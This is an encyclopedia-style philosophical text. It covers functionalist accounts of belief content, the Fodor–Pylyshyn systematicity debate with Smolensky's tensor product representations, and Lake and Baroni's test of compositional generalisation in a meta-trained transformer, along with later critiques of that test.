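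Stalnaker answered by giving up the assumption that a person has only one map. People can be in several belief states at once, each guiding them in different circumstances. Lewis gave an example from his own life in "Logic for Equivocators" (1982). He had once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. No possible situation fits all three beliefs, but he could rely on different ones on different occasions.

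Separate compartments also explain how people can learn something by thinking. Suppose one of Dora's compartments contains the belief that Ann saw Bill, and another contains the belief that if Ann saw Bill, Carl left.

| Compartment | Situations left open |
|---|---|
| Ann saw Bill | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| If Ann saw Bill, Carl left | 1, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| The two combined | 1, 3 |

Each compartment leaves open situations in which Carl stayed (2 and 4 in the first, 6 and 8 in the second), so Dora doesn't believe that he left until she combines the two compartments.

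Compartmentalization can't explain ignorance of a theorem without the reply about sentences, because every compartment contains every necessary truth. Together the two replies can answer Field, since the student may know what each word means in a separate compartment and not yet have combined this knowledge. But she then needs one state for "prime", another for "infinitely many" and another for how English joins them, and these are very close to the states for words that Evans described. The account therefore needs something like structure in the believer to avoid structure in contents.

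Scott Soames argued in "Direct Reference, Propositional Attitudes, and Semantic Content" (1987) that beliefs about names cause trouble too. The following version of his argument is about Carl, who doesn't realise that his neighbour Ann is Dr Reed.

1. Carl believes that "Ann" refers to Ann and that "Dr Reed" refers to Dr Reed.
2. A name contributes only its bearer to a content. So Carl believes, of one woman, that "Ann" refers to her and "Dr Reed" refers to her.
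3. In every situation in which this is true, the two names refer to the same person. Adding "and the two names refer to the same person" therefore leaves the set of situations unchanged.
4. So Carl believes the longer conjunction as well.
5. Whoever believes a conjunction believes each part of it. So Carl believes that the two names refer to the same person.

He plainly doesn't. Soames kept the second step, Russell's view of names, and concluded that contents must have structure. Lewis and Stalnaker could instead reject the second step and say that the situations Carl leaves open contain two women, one who lives next door and one called Dr Reed. This describes Carl's state of mind well, but it also means that "Carl believes that 'Ann' refers to Ann" reports his belief only indirectly, because neither woman in those situations need be Ann herself.

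### Beliefs about one's own pain

Lewis changed his account of content in "Attitudes *De Dicto* and *De Se*" (1979) to cover beliefs people have about themselves. He imagined two gods who know every truth about which situation they are in. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is. Since neither has any situation left to rule out, Lewis concluded that each lacks a belief that attributes a property to himself. On this view, if Ann believes that she is in pain, she attributes being in pain to herself.

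Functionalists have to mention such beliefs in their theories. Lewis wrote in 1966 that an experience tends to make us aware of it, and he counted it a virtue of his method that it could include this tendency in the definition. The toy theory therefore needs another clause:

5. If x is in pain and introspects, x believes that x is in pain.

The word "pain" occurs twice here, once for Ann's state and once in the content of her belief. Bealer (1997), in *Self-Consciousness*, argues that the second occurrence makes the definition fail. If R₄ replaces "introspects", the clause becomes "if x has R₁ and R₄, x bears R₂ to the proposition that x has R₁". Suppose Ann is in pain and introspects, and the firing of C-fibres plays the role of pain in her.

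1. Ann has R₁ and R₄, so she bears R₂ to the proposition that she has R₁.
2. R₁ is the firing of C-fibres, so this is the proposition that her C-fibres are firing.
3. By the definition of belief, anyone who bears R₂ to a proposition believes it.
4. So Ann believes that her C-fibres are firing.

Ann may never have heard of C-fibres, and nobody discovers nerve cells by introspection. Treating contents as sets of situations does not solve this problem, because if Ann could be in pain without C-fibres, as functionalists suppose, "Ann is in pain" and "Ann's C-fibres are firing" are true in different situations and so have different contents.

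Lewis had an answer that other functionalists lack, because he thought that human pain is the firing of C-fibres. He could say that Ann has a belief about that state without thinking of it as a state of her nerves, and Båve allows that this may be enough for a view like Lewis's. Bealer disagrees. In *The Self-Consciousness Argument*, he imagines Ann's equivalent in another species, whose thoughts have different realisers. If each thinks that she is thinking something, each can conclude that somebody is thinking something, and they will agree. They could not agree if one were thinking about a state of human brains and the other about a state that no human has.

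Functionalists could leave the second "pain" in clause 5 as it is, but then the definition of belief contains a mental term and is circular. They could drop the clause, but Bealer replies that this is arbitrary, since mental states are supposed to be defined by all their characteristic interactions, and that C-fibres would still fit the weaker theory. Or they could follow Fodor and put an inner sentence in place of the content. Replacing a predicate would then no longer change what Ann believes, because clause 5 would mention only the inner symbol.

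Bealer thinks inner sentences only postpone the problem. Suppose Dora believes that she believes something, and that her inner sentence contains a symbol B for believing. To define believing, Fodor must say what inner sentences mean, including those that contain B. But B means believing, the relation he is trying to define. A common technical solution is to divide belief or thought into levels. Level 0 contains thoughts that aren't about thinking, level 1 contains thoughts about thinking at level 0, and so on, so each level can be defined in terms of the one below.

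Descartes's *cogito* doesn't fit into this hierarchy. When someone thinks "I am thinking something", the thought is true because they are thinking it, and it would be true even if they were thinking nothing at any lower level. Everyday conversation doesn't fit either. If Carl says "Most people think many things" and Dora replies "I certainly do, and you've just stated one of them", she must mean the same thing by "think" as he does.

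### What kind of functionalism survives

Bealer's conclusion depends on a distinction between two kinds of functionalism. *Ontological* functionalists say that mental properties are built out of their realisers. *Ideological* functionalists say only how to pick out mental properties by the way they interact. Bealer illustrates the difference with David Hume's example of a missing shade of blue. Someone who has seen every other shade could define the missing one as the shade of blue that is none of those. The definition would be correct, but the missing shade would not be built out of the others.

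Ideological definitions look almost the same as Lewis's, except that R₁ can be pain itself and not just a realiser of pain. Under clause 5, Ann then has the right belief. Sydney Shoemaker, a leading defender of the ontological version, switched to definitions of this kind in response to Bealer.

In Bealer's view, anyone who does so gives up functionalism's main attraction. On the original definitions, if a creature's physical states play the right roles, it follows by logic that the creature is in pain, because that is all being in pain amounts to. On the new definitions, this no longer follows. Bealer concludes that the link between body and mind is either a law of nature or a necessity that nobody can explain, and that mental properties are basic and non-physical. The last step assumes that pain isn't identical to any one physical property, which most functionalists accept because they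 think Martians could be in pain. A physicalist who claims only that physical facts determine mental facts can consistently accept the unexplained necessity, but then has no answer to the demand for realisation.

Bealer adds that even ideological definitions fail unless they are restricted to natural properties. He claims that one can construct artificial properties that interact in exactly the same pattern as mental ones, so we could not tell the two apart by the pattern alone. Quine's proxy functions raise a similar difficulty for reference.

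### Bealer's argument from 1993

An earlier argument by Bealer also relies on natural relations, and is meant to work even if belief, desire and every other kind of mental state has a physical definition. He asks what all such states have in common that makes them about something. A list of their separate definitions would not answer this, just as a list of games does not explain what makes something a game.

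Bealer's own answer begins with propositions. The proposition that Ann saw Bill is about Ann because she is one of its constituents, whether or not anyone believes it. Dora's belief is about Ann because Dora stands in a certain kind of relation to that proposition. Bealer gives three features that distinguish such relations. They hold contingently, they can hold whether or not the proposition is true, and someone can stand in them to one proposition but not to another that is true in all the same situations, as in the example of the shoes.

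A relation can have all three marks without being a kind of thought. Suppose a thing *tags* the proposition that it is green if it is green, and the proposition that it is blue if it is any other colour. A green leaf then tags a true proposition, and a red brick tags a false one. Each might have tagged a different proposition, and neither tags every equivalent of the one it tags. Tagging therefore has all three marks, but leaves and bricks don't think. Bealer sees no way to exclude such cases except to require that the relation be natural, and tagging is obviously artificial.

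He then argues that traditional materialists cannot accept natural relations between thinkers and propositions. The natural relations in physics hold among physical things, quantities, places and times. If two mathematicians had exactly the same thoughts about mathematics all their lives, but bodies with almost nothing in common, they would seem alike in an important respect. A materialist who recognises only physical similarities would have to deny that they are.

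Stalnaker would reject the third mark, since he thinks that propositions true in all the same situations are the same proposition. Physicalists who are unwilling to accept that view can question what Bealer says about naturalness. Lewis thought that naturalness comes in degrees, so believing could be natural enough to be distinguished from tagging and still have a definition in terms of physics. Even then, Bealer would not count believing as a physical relation, because it relates a person to a proposition. But he also says he is using "materialism" in its traditional sense, and that some philosophers who now call themselves materialists might accept his conclusions.

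### Separate variables for concepts

Michael Tooley replied in 2001 that the definitions Bealer criticises use the wrong method. In clause 5, the first "pain" concerns something that causes a belief, which only a property in the world can do. The second occurs inside a report of what Ann believes, and Tooley thinks it concerns a *concept*. A correct definition therefore needs two kinds of variable, one for properties and one for concepts. Clause 5 then becomes, roughly, "if x has the property R₁ and introspects, x bears R₂ to a proposition containing the concept K₁". It no longer follows that Ann believes anything about C-fibres.

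Tooley supports this diagnosis with a parallel argument. If Bealer's reasoning were sound, similar reasoning would show that some terms apply to things because of their ordinary physical properties and yet have no definition of Ramsey's kind. Tooley finds this very implausible and blames the method of definition. He thereby concedes that definitions with only one kind of variable don't work for theories about beliefs.

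Bealer had considered concepts in 1997, asking what connects K₁ with R₁. If the theory specifies that K₁ is a concept of R₁, then K₁ is a concept of firing C-fibres, and the original problem returns. If it doesn't, it seems to leave out what makes Ann's belief a belief about pain. Bealer also appeals to self-attribution, which is central to Lewis's account. People attribute properties, not concepts, to themselves, so Bealer thinks the original argument applies directly to self-attribution.

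### Concepts defined by role

Båve accepts that Bealer has refuted the standard form of reductive functionalism, but combines functionalism with conceptual role semantics to answer the question about K₁. For Båve, a concept is a type of mental event, defined by its role in a person's thinking. The concept *and*, for example, is the type of event whose role is to take people from two beliefs to their conjunction and back. Part of the role of the concept *pain* is that people in pain tend to form beliefs containing it. The theory has separate variables for the property of being in pain and the concept *pain*, and describes each by what it does.

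The theory must not include the statement that the concept *pain* refers to pain. That statement is true, but if it were in the theory, replacing the theory's terms with variables would again make Ann's concept refer to firing C-fibres. Båve argues that it can be left out because the definition need not include every truth about the mind. Reference can be settled afterwards by a principle like Lewis's, that a concept refers to whatever best fits the beliefs people are disposed to form with it. Attributing pain to oneself is treated similarly, as believing a proposition that contains a concept of pain and a concept of oneself.

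Båve thinks pain is bound to be the best fit, because people's dispositions to form beliefs about pain match what the theory says about it. It is less clear that pain fits Ann's beliefs better than firing C-fibres do, because in her, injury causes C-fibres to fire and their firing makes her wince. Pain fits better if she believes that Martians could be in pain, but a child with no opinion about other species seems to have the concept of pain too.

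The *cogito* causes Båve no difficulty, because it involves only the relation of believing and the concept of believing, and the same concept occurs however deeply one belief is embedded in another. But he concedes that his reply fails if, as Fodor thought, we cannot say which concept someone has without saying what it refers to. The problem about brown cows is one reason to doubt that roles are enough to settle which concept someone has.

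Båve's contents also have parts. In his notation, the proposition that Mary loves John is C(**love**, **Mary**, **John**), the type of event in which someone joins those three concepts in that order. A functionalist who gives this reply to Bealer can no longer treat the content of a belief as just a set of situations, and must explain how brain events combine concepts.

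## Smolensky's vectors: constituents in a neural network

If Båve is right that a thought joins several concepts, a physicalist has to explain how a brain joins them. Fodor answered that the brain puts symbols in a row, but brain cells look more like a *neural network*, a large collection of simple units that affect one another through connections. Each unit has a number for its level of activity, and each connection has a number for its strength, called its weight. A unit's activity depends on the sum of the activities of the units connected to it, each multiplied by the weight of its connection. For instance, if a unit receives activities of 1 and 0.5 through weights of 0.4 and −0.2, the total is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Many networks apply a further rule to the total, such as a threshold below which the unit stays off. A network learns when a training procedure adjusts its weights to bring its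 output closer to the right answer. A list of activities is a *vector*. In a *distributed* representation, the vehicle of a content is a vector spread over many units, each of which also helps to represent many other contents.

### The systematicity argument

Researchers who model the mind with such networks are called connectionists. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), argued that networks could not replace inner symbols in a theory of thought. In outline:

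1. Thought is systematic. Whoever can think that Ann saw Bill can think that Bill saw Ann, and this is no accident.
2. Inner symbols explain this fact, because a complex symbol literally contains the symbols for its parts, and mental operations respond to how those parts are arranged.
3. A network that lacks such representations and operations does not explain it.
4. A network that has them implements a system of symbols, so it is not an alternative to one.

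They concluded that connectionists were at best describing the machinery that runs the symbols.

In defence of the first premise, Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. Someone could learn from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, and still have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. A native speaker who can say one can say the other. They claimed that nobody has a "punctate" mind either, capable of exactly seventy-four unrelated thoughts. They were willing to bet that the same is true of animals, since it would be odd if we could train an animal to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but could never train it to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They allowed for exceptions, such as an animal that responds to the shape of a predator as an unanalysed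 whole.

The third premise rests on an example. Suppose one node of a network is labeled "A and B", another is labeled "A", and activity in the first causes activity in the second. The network then infers A from "A and B". The label "A and B" contains the label "A", but neither node is part of the other, and the network would run the same way if we changed the labels. An engineer could just as easily build a network that infers P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q", or one that draws the inference only from premises it acquired on certain days. Fodor's copying machine has a single rule for all these cases. Making each node out of a thousand units doesn't change this, because those units need not mean anything on their own.

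Fodor and Pylyshyn also considered a network that represents "Ann saw Bill" by turning on three features, *Ann-agent*, *saw* and *Bill-patient*, where the agent is the one who sees and the patient is the one seen. Despite their names, *Ann-agent* and *Ann-patient* are as unrelated as any other two features, so a mind could have one without the other. The features also can't always distinguish one pair of events from another, since "Ann saw Bill and Carl heard Dora" turns on the same six features as "Ann saw Dora and Carl heard Bill". More specific features, such as *agent of a seeing of Bill*, would distinguish them, but the network would need roughly as many features as there are sentences.

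These objections are convincing against networks of labelled nodes. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought nobody had indicated how else a network could do what structured symbols do.

### Multiplying names by roles

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky developed a method in response to them. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky 1990) discusses NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. Its input was a string of seven letters, with a separate pool of units for each position. An "a" in the first position therefore shared no units with an "a" in the second, much like *Ann-agent* and *Ann-patient*. Smolensky wanted a vector for each role and for each thing that could fill it, and a general way of joining the two.

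He joined them with the *tensor product*. If **v** is a vector of *n* numbers and **w** a vector of *m* numbers, then **v** ⊗ **w** consists of all *n* × *m* products of a number in **v** with a number in **w**. Let

Ann = (1, 0), Bill = (0, 1), agent = (0.6, 0.8), patient = (0.8, −0.6).

To keep the vectors short, we can suppose that this part of the network represents only who saw whom, so it needs no vector for seeing. Binding Ann to the role of agent gives a grid of four numbers, and so does binding Bill to the role of patient. The sum of the two grids represents "Ann saw Bill".

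| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Ann ⊗ agent | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0) |
| Bill ⊗ patient | (0, 0) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| "Ann saw Bill" (their sum) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| "Bill saw Ann" | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) |

To find out who did the seeing in "Ann saw Bill", we multiply each row by the agent vector:

- top row: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1
- bottom row: 0.8 × 0.6 + (−0.6) × 0.8 = 0

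The result is (1, 0), the vector for Ann. The patient vector gives (0, 1), the vector for Bill. Networks are well suited to this calculation, since they multiply activities by weights and add the results. If we had simply added the vectors for Ann and Bill, we would have got (1, 1) for both sentences and lost the order.

No single unit stands for Ann. The unit at the top left has an activity of 0.6 when Ann sees Bill and 0.8 when Bill sees Ann. In this example, though, the top row as a whole represents only Ann. If we choose (0.8, 0.6) for Ann and (0.6, −0.8) for Bill, "Ann saw Bill" has the rows (0.96, 0.28) and (−0.28, 0.96), and every unit depends on both people. The 0.96 at the top left is 0.48 from Ann plus 0.48 from Bill. Taking the dot product of each row with the agent vector still gives Ann's vector exactly. If we instead choose (1, 0) for agent and (0, 1) for patient and keep the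 original vectors for the names, each unit stands for one person in one role, like the features Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised. Smolensky showed that nearly all earlier ways of representing structure in networks were special cases of his method.

Retrieval is exact only while the network has enough capacity to keep its roles separate. Suppose we added a third role, for where the event happened, and gave it the vector (1, 0). This overlaps with the agent vector, so retrieving the agent would return the vector for Ann plus 0.6 times the vector for the place. Role vectors with more components could keep all three roles separate. Adding roles beyond the network's capacity makes retrieval gradually less accurate.

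A network can also embed a sentence in a larger one by binding the whole grid for "Ann saw Bill" to a further role, such as *first half of a conjunction*. This keeps two events separate. If we only added the grids for "Ann saw Bill" and "Claire saw Dan", probing with the agent vector would return Ann plus Claire, and nothing would show whom each saw. But the grids grow quickly. With 100 numbers for each name and 10 for each role, a network needs 1,000 units for a simple sentence, 10,000 for a sentence inside another, and 100,000 for one more level. Gayler describes a family of later methods, called vector symbolic architectures, that descend from Smolensky's. Several of them keep every vector the same length, but this makes retrieval only approximate.

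### Are vector constituents causes?

Fodor and McLaughlin, in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990), objected that Smolensky's constituents can't cause anything. They stipulated that one symbol is a classical constituent of another only if it is present whenever the other is. The word "Ann" is on the page whenever someone writes "Ann saw Bill", but when the four units have the activities 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and −0.6, the vector (1, 0) is not in the network unless some further process retrieves it. Since something that isn't present can't cause anything, they argued, the network's operations can't be responding to its constituents. Fodor and McLaughlin were willing to say that the grid has constituents in an extended sense, but they accused Smolensky of confusing having a structure with representing one, as someone would who thought the five-word phrase "a sentence with three words"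 had three words because it represents something that does.

Smolensky accepted that nothing in his networks does both jobs that symbols do in Fodor's machine. Whole patterns of activity carry the meanings, while individual units and weights determine what happens next. He thought the constituents still explain what a network does, because without them we couldn't say why the same weights give the right result for so many different thoughts. Guarini's *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* uses this two-level division to argue that networks can account for systematicity without implementing classical symbols. The exchange went on for years. McLaughlin's *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture* (1997) is only a partial reply to a sixty-seven-page paper by Smolensky.

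The grid for "Ann saw Bill" makes it possible to check whether an operation can depend on structure without first retrieving the parts. Take the four weights

| | to first unit | to second unit |
|---|---|---|
| from first unit | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| from second unit | 0.28 | −0.96 |

and apply them to each row. The top row, (0.6, 0.8), becomes

(0.6 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.28, 0.6 × 0.28 − 0.8 × 0.96) = (0.8, −0.6),

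and the bottom row, (0.8, −0.6), becomes (0.6, 0.8). In one step the network has turned "Ann saw Bill" into "Bill saw Ann", and the vectors for Ann and Bill never appeared separately. The same weights exchange the roles of any two people, because they depend only on the role vectors. The philosopher David Chalmers reported something similar in 1990 with a network that learned its own vectors for sentences. A second network learned to turn the vector for an active sentence into the vector for its passive form without taking it apart, and it also managed sentences that were not in its training.

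Fodor and McLaughlin were therefore right that the parts need not be present as separate items, but that doesn't mean they have no effect. Suppose Claire has a vector too, and we subtract Ann ⊗ agent from the grid and add Claire ⊗ agent. The network's output for who did the seeing will change from Ann to Claire, while its output for who was seen will still be Bill. If a cause is something we can change to change an effect, then Ann ⊗ agent is a cause of the network's output.

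A harder problem is that we can divide the same grid differently. The numbers for "Ann saw Bill" are also the sum of

(0.6, 0.8) ⊗ (1, 0) and (0.8, −0.6) ⊗ (0, 1),

which would make (1, 0) and (0, 1) the roles and give them different fillers. The four activities do not favour either division. The rest of the network can, if its weights retrieve fillers with (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) and never with the alternatives. This is the kind of evidence that Evans and Davies looked for in speakers, and it likewise leaves open whom the part refers to. Schweizer, in *The Elimination of Meaning in Computational Theories of Mind*, goes further and argues that content does no work in symbol systems or in networks, since both would process their inputs in the same way whatever their states meant. If so, Fodor and McLaughlin can't use the charge of causal idleness to favour symbols over vectors as bearers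 of content.

### Functional composition

The philosopher Tim van Gelder thought that the two sides disagreed about how a whole can be composed of its parts. In *concatenative* composition, the parts are present in the whole, as words are in a sentence. *Functional* composition requires only reliable, general procedures for producing the whole from the parts and for getting the parts back.

Gödel's method of coding formulas as numbers is a standard example. Let 3 stand for Ann and 5 for Bill, and let the code for "*x* saw *y*" be the product of 2 to the power of *x*'s number and 3 to the power of *y*'s number.

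- "Ann saw Bill": 2³ × 3⁵ = 1,944
- "Bill saw Ann": 2⁵ × 3³ = 864

We can recover the parts of 1,944 by dividing it by 2 three times and then by 3 five times, but the numeral "1,944" contains neither a 3 nor a 5.

This example also shows why functional composition is not enough to explain how people think. A machine that stored thoughts as Gödel numbers might have to factorise them every time it drew an inference, and the numbers would then be no more useful than a well-organised code. Smolensky's grids do better because a network can operate on them directly, as in the exchange of roles above.

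Van Gelder thought functional composition was a real alternative to the language of thought. Aydede disagrees in *Language of Thought* (1997). He argues that the language of thought hypothesis requires representations with a combinatorial syntax and meaning, and processes that are causally sensitive to that syntax. Whether the parts are literally present is, in his view, a detail of implementation. If vectors met both requirements, they would be a new and perhaps exciting kind of language of thought, but Aydede did not think anyone yet knew whether networks could be fully sensitive to structure without explicit parts. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* similarly argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails but their conclusion survives the counterexamples that Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers proposed.

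Smolensky denied that he was merely implementing symbols. A network that did only that might be faster and cope better with damage, but it would be as brittle as any other symbolic system. He compared his approach to quantum physics, where separate kinds of particle correspond to structures within a continuous space. He expected the brain to work by satisfying many loose constraints at once, and symbolic rules to describe the results only approximately.

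Smolensky suggested in 1988 that representations vary with their context, as in the earlier example of coffee, and share only a family resemblance. This flexibility makes it hard to explain inference by form. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied with an example: turtles are slower than rabbits, rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" stood for a slightly different relation each time, the premises would not guarantee the conclusion. In the tensor product, the vector for Ann is exactly the same in every thought about her, which avoids this difficulty but also makes the grids look like symbols in another format. A physicalist can accept either description, because in both cases physical states explain why a thinker with one ability also has related ones.

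### Do symbols guarantee systematicity?

A symbol system need not be systematic either. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) describes how to build an unsystematic one. A grammar could put Ann's symbol in one class and the symbols for Bill and Claire in another, and accept only sentences that begin with a symbol from the first class. A machine with this grammar could represent "Ann saw Bill" but not "Bill saw Ann", even though its sentences have parts and it may process them according to their form.

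Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that symbol systems are systematic by default. The gap requires an extra distinction in the grammar, which would need motivation, whereas a network needs extra constraints to avoid gaps. Their example is a language of four sentences. It has 2⁴ = 16 possible lookup tables, one for each selection of sentences, and nothing about the tables would explain why every mind that used the language had all four.

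The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa thinks this standard counts against both sides. To explain systematicity, a theory must do more than allow for it or add a convenient assumption that produces it. He compares the case to explaining why Mercury and Venus never appear far from the sun. Ptolemy's system could accommodate this by assuming that certain circular motions kept pace with one another, but in Copernicus's system it follows from their orbits being inside the earth's. Aizawa argues that defenders of symbols are in Ptolemy's position because they have to assume a grammar without gaps, just as connectionists have to assume a suitable set of connections.

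Hadley argues that if classical systems satisfy Fodor and McLaughlin's demand that systematicity follow from the laws governing a mind at all, some networks satisfy it in the same sense. The tensor product supports his argument. A network with one general mechanism for binding names to roles can represent both "Ann saw Bill" and "Bill saw Ann", and an engineer would have to add something to prevent it from representing Bill as the agent. Many other networks have no such mechanism, but many symbolic programs aren't systematic either, including the lookup table in the first section.

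Steven Phillips and William Wilson tried to remove the need for extra assumptions with category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures by the mappings between them. One of its basic notions is a *product*. Let A be the set of possible agents and P the set of possible patients. A set S, with one mapping that picks out the agent of each member and another that picks out the patient, is a product of A and P if it meets this condition:

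for any set Z with mappings *f* to A and *g* to P, there is exactly one mapping *h* from Z to S such that the agent of *h*(*z*) is *f*(*z*) and the patient of *h*(*z*) is *g*(*z*), for every *z* in Z.

Suppose S contained thoughts for Ann seeing Ann, Ann seeing Bill and Bill seeing Bill, but not for Bill seeing Ann. Let Z have a single member, which *f* maps to Bill and *g* to Ann. No member of S has Bill as agent and Ann as patient, so there is no suitable *h*, and S is not a product. If S contained two thoughts for Bill seeing Ann, there would be two suitable mappings instead of the required one, so S would still not be a product. A product therefore contains exactly one thought for each combination of agent and patient.

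This definition precisely describes the systems that have to be systematic, and it doesn't mention symbols or networks, so either could satisfy it. But physicalists still need to know why brains would contain products rather than sets with gaps. Learning or evolution might explain this, because a single mechanism that works for every combination is easier to acquire than a separate one for each.

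### Systematic behaviour and systematic representation

Much recent research, such as Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni's experiment, tests whether trained networks can handle new combinations of familiar words. In a survey of this research, *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) object that most of the tests measure behaviour, while Fodor and Pylyshyn made a claim about representations. A system can pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to detect. In one task, for example, an animal sees two identical shapes and has to choose another identical pair over a mismatched pair. Psychologists took success as evidence that an animal understands the relation *same*, until experiments showed that some animals were responding only to how varied the items were.

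How much a test can show depends partly on the network's training data. Vegner and colleagues use three levels of systematicity that Hadley defined in 1994.

| Level | What the system can handle |
|---|---|
| Weak | New combinations of words, each in a position it occupied in training |
| Quasi | The same, including sentences inside other sentences |
| Strong | Words in positions they never occupied in training, including inside other sentences |

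If a network has encountered "Bill" only as the name of someone who was seen, it needs strong systematicity to process "Bill saw Ann" correctly. It needs only weak systematicity if it has already encountered "Bill saw Claire" and "Carl saw Ann".

Even a well-designed test leaves it uncertain whether a network has systematic representations. A network that fails may have them but have another part that cannot use them, much as a distracted child may fail to show what they know. Fodor and Pylyshyn would expect a network that passes to have systematic representations, but Vegner and colleagues point out that only examining its internal activity can confirm this. If researchers found a network that passed without such representations, they would have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. One way to examine a network, which McCoy (2025) describes, is to train a set of tensor products to approximate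 its internal vectors and see how closely they fit. He hypothesizes that trained networks come to have tensor product structure implicitly, without anyone designing them to have it.

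## Lake and Baroni's network: a test of recombination

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) claimed to have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge with an ordinary network. They taught the network and a group of people the same invented language, then tested both on word combinations that neither had seen. The current dispute over whether trained networks can recombine parts grew largely out of this experiment.

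### A word learned alone

The language has seven words. Four stand for coloured discs and three for operations on discs. Learners see 14 examples, and in one version that Lake and Baroni used, these include:

| Words | Discs |
|---|---|
| dax | yellow |
| fep | red |
| blicket | pink |
| gazzer | green |
| dax wif | yellow yellow yellow |
| blicket wif | pink pink pink |
| blicket zup fep | pink red pink |
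| dax kiki blicket | pink yellow |
| blicket kiki fep wif | red red red pink |

"Wif" seems to mean "three times". "Zup" puts the first colour on both sides of the second, and "kiki" swaps what comes before and after it. The last example shows that "wif" applies before "kiki", since the other order would give red pink three times.

"Gazzer" occurs in only one of the 14 examples, by itself, but it occurs in all ten test items. The simplest is "gazzer wif". If "wif" means "thrice" whatever word it follows, the answer is green green green. A longer item, "fep kiki gazzer wif", takes three steps:

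1. "Gazzer" gives green.
2. "Wif" turns this into green green green.
3. "Kiki" puts these discs before the red disc for "fep", which gives green green green red.

Someone who had memorised "dax wif" and "blicket wif" as unanalysed phrases could not answer. The items therefore test composition, order and recombination. They also test a simple form of embedding, since one phrase can occur inside another. They don't test unity, because a row of discs is only a list and cannot be true or false.

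### A hundred thousand small languages

The network was a transformer, the type behind most language models, with about 1.4 million adjustable numbers, called weights. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar. "Wif" might mean "thrice" in one episode and stand for a colour in the next, so the network gained nothing by storing a fixed meaning for it. In each episode, it received the examples and a test item as one input, and had to work out the meanings from the examples. Lake and Baroni call this procedure *meta-learning for compositionality*, because the network learns how to learn a language from a few examples. They excluded the grammar used in the human test from the training, and the network's weights stayed fixed during the test.

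They also wanted the network to make the kinds of mistakes people make, so in a fifth of cases they trained it towards a typical error instead of the right answer. The error was either giving one disc for each word, as if every word named a colour, or applying an operation with its two inputs reversed.

Twenty-five people took the test with the examples still on the screen. The table compares their answers with answers sampled from the best of ten trained networks.

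| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Exactly right when the answer was longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that gave one disc for each word | 24.4% | 56.3% |

A person who knew that an answer had two discs and guessed their colours from the six available would be right 2.8% of the time. The best network got every item right when it gave its most probable answer instead of a sampled one. Lake and Baroni's ten runs averaged 92.9%. A network with the same architecture, trained only on the 14 examples, got every test item wrong in all ten runs, so the success depended on how the network was trained.

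The close match in the first row of the table is weak evidence that the network works as people do, because Lake and Baroni had trained it to be wrong about a fifth of the time. A more interesting result is that the network tended to do worse on the same items as people, with a correlation of 0.79, though there were only ten items. The network could also learn operations that were not in its training. One turned any two colours A and B into BBBABBAB. Across 26 new operations of this length, the network was right more than 99% of the time.

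In a separate test, Lake and Baroni had networks translate commands such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice" into sequences of actions, after seeing "jump" only by itself in training. The error rate was 0.22% with the new training method and 99.27% with ordinary training. But the new method failed every time when commands required longer sequences of actions than those in training. Lake and Baroni concluded that their method lets a network handle a new item only if the task as a whole resembles the tasks it was trained on. Over the whole of training, no word was new to any position, so "gazzer wif" looks like a test of strong systematicity on Hadley's scale only if we consider just the 14 examples, in which "gazzer" never occurs next to another word.

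Lake and Baroni also gave the test to GPT-4, which had no special training for it. It got 58% right when the examples ran from shortest to longest and all ten questions came at once, but only 14% when the order was random. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these figures are poor evidence about current models.

### A hundred new strings

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested a version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers. They kept the original examples but replaced the test item with 100 randomly generated strings, and tried each string under every assignment of words to colours.

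| The network answered correctly | Number of strings |
|---|---|
| under every assignment | 51 |
| under some assignments | 24 |
| under none | 25 |

One of the strings it often got wrong closely resembles an item from the original test:

- original: gazzer zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif
- new: dax zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif

Goodale and Mascarenhas compare this to a person who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Dan introduced Claire to Anne". The comparison is slightly unfair, because the new string is harder. The answer to the original item is six green discs, so a network could ignore the swap required by "kiki" and still get it right. The new answer, green green green yellow green yellow, depends on the swap. But anyone who had understood the three operations could work it out, and the network did so under only 46% of assignments.

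Accuracy on this string also depended on which colour the learner had seen only by itself. It was 62% if the colour was green and 16% if it was yellow, although nothing in the grammar distinguishes the two. Shuffling the examples, as Lake suggested, raised overall accuracy to 64%, but accuracy for yellow was still only 41%. Some of the errors fit a different grouping of the words, in which "zup" applies last. If we count answers that use that grouping as correct, accuracy rises to at most 70% in the original order and 86% when shuffled. But one of the 14 examples rules that grouping out. "Fep zup dax kiki blicket" gives pink red yellow red, and pink can come first only if "kiki" applies last.

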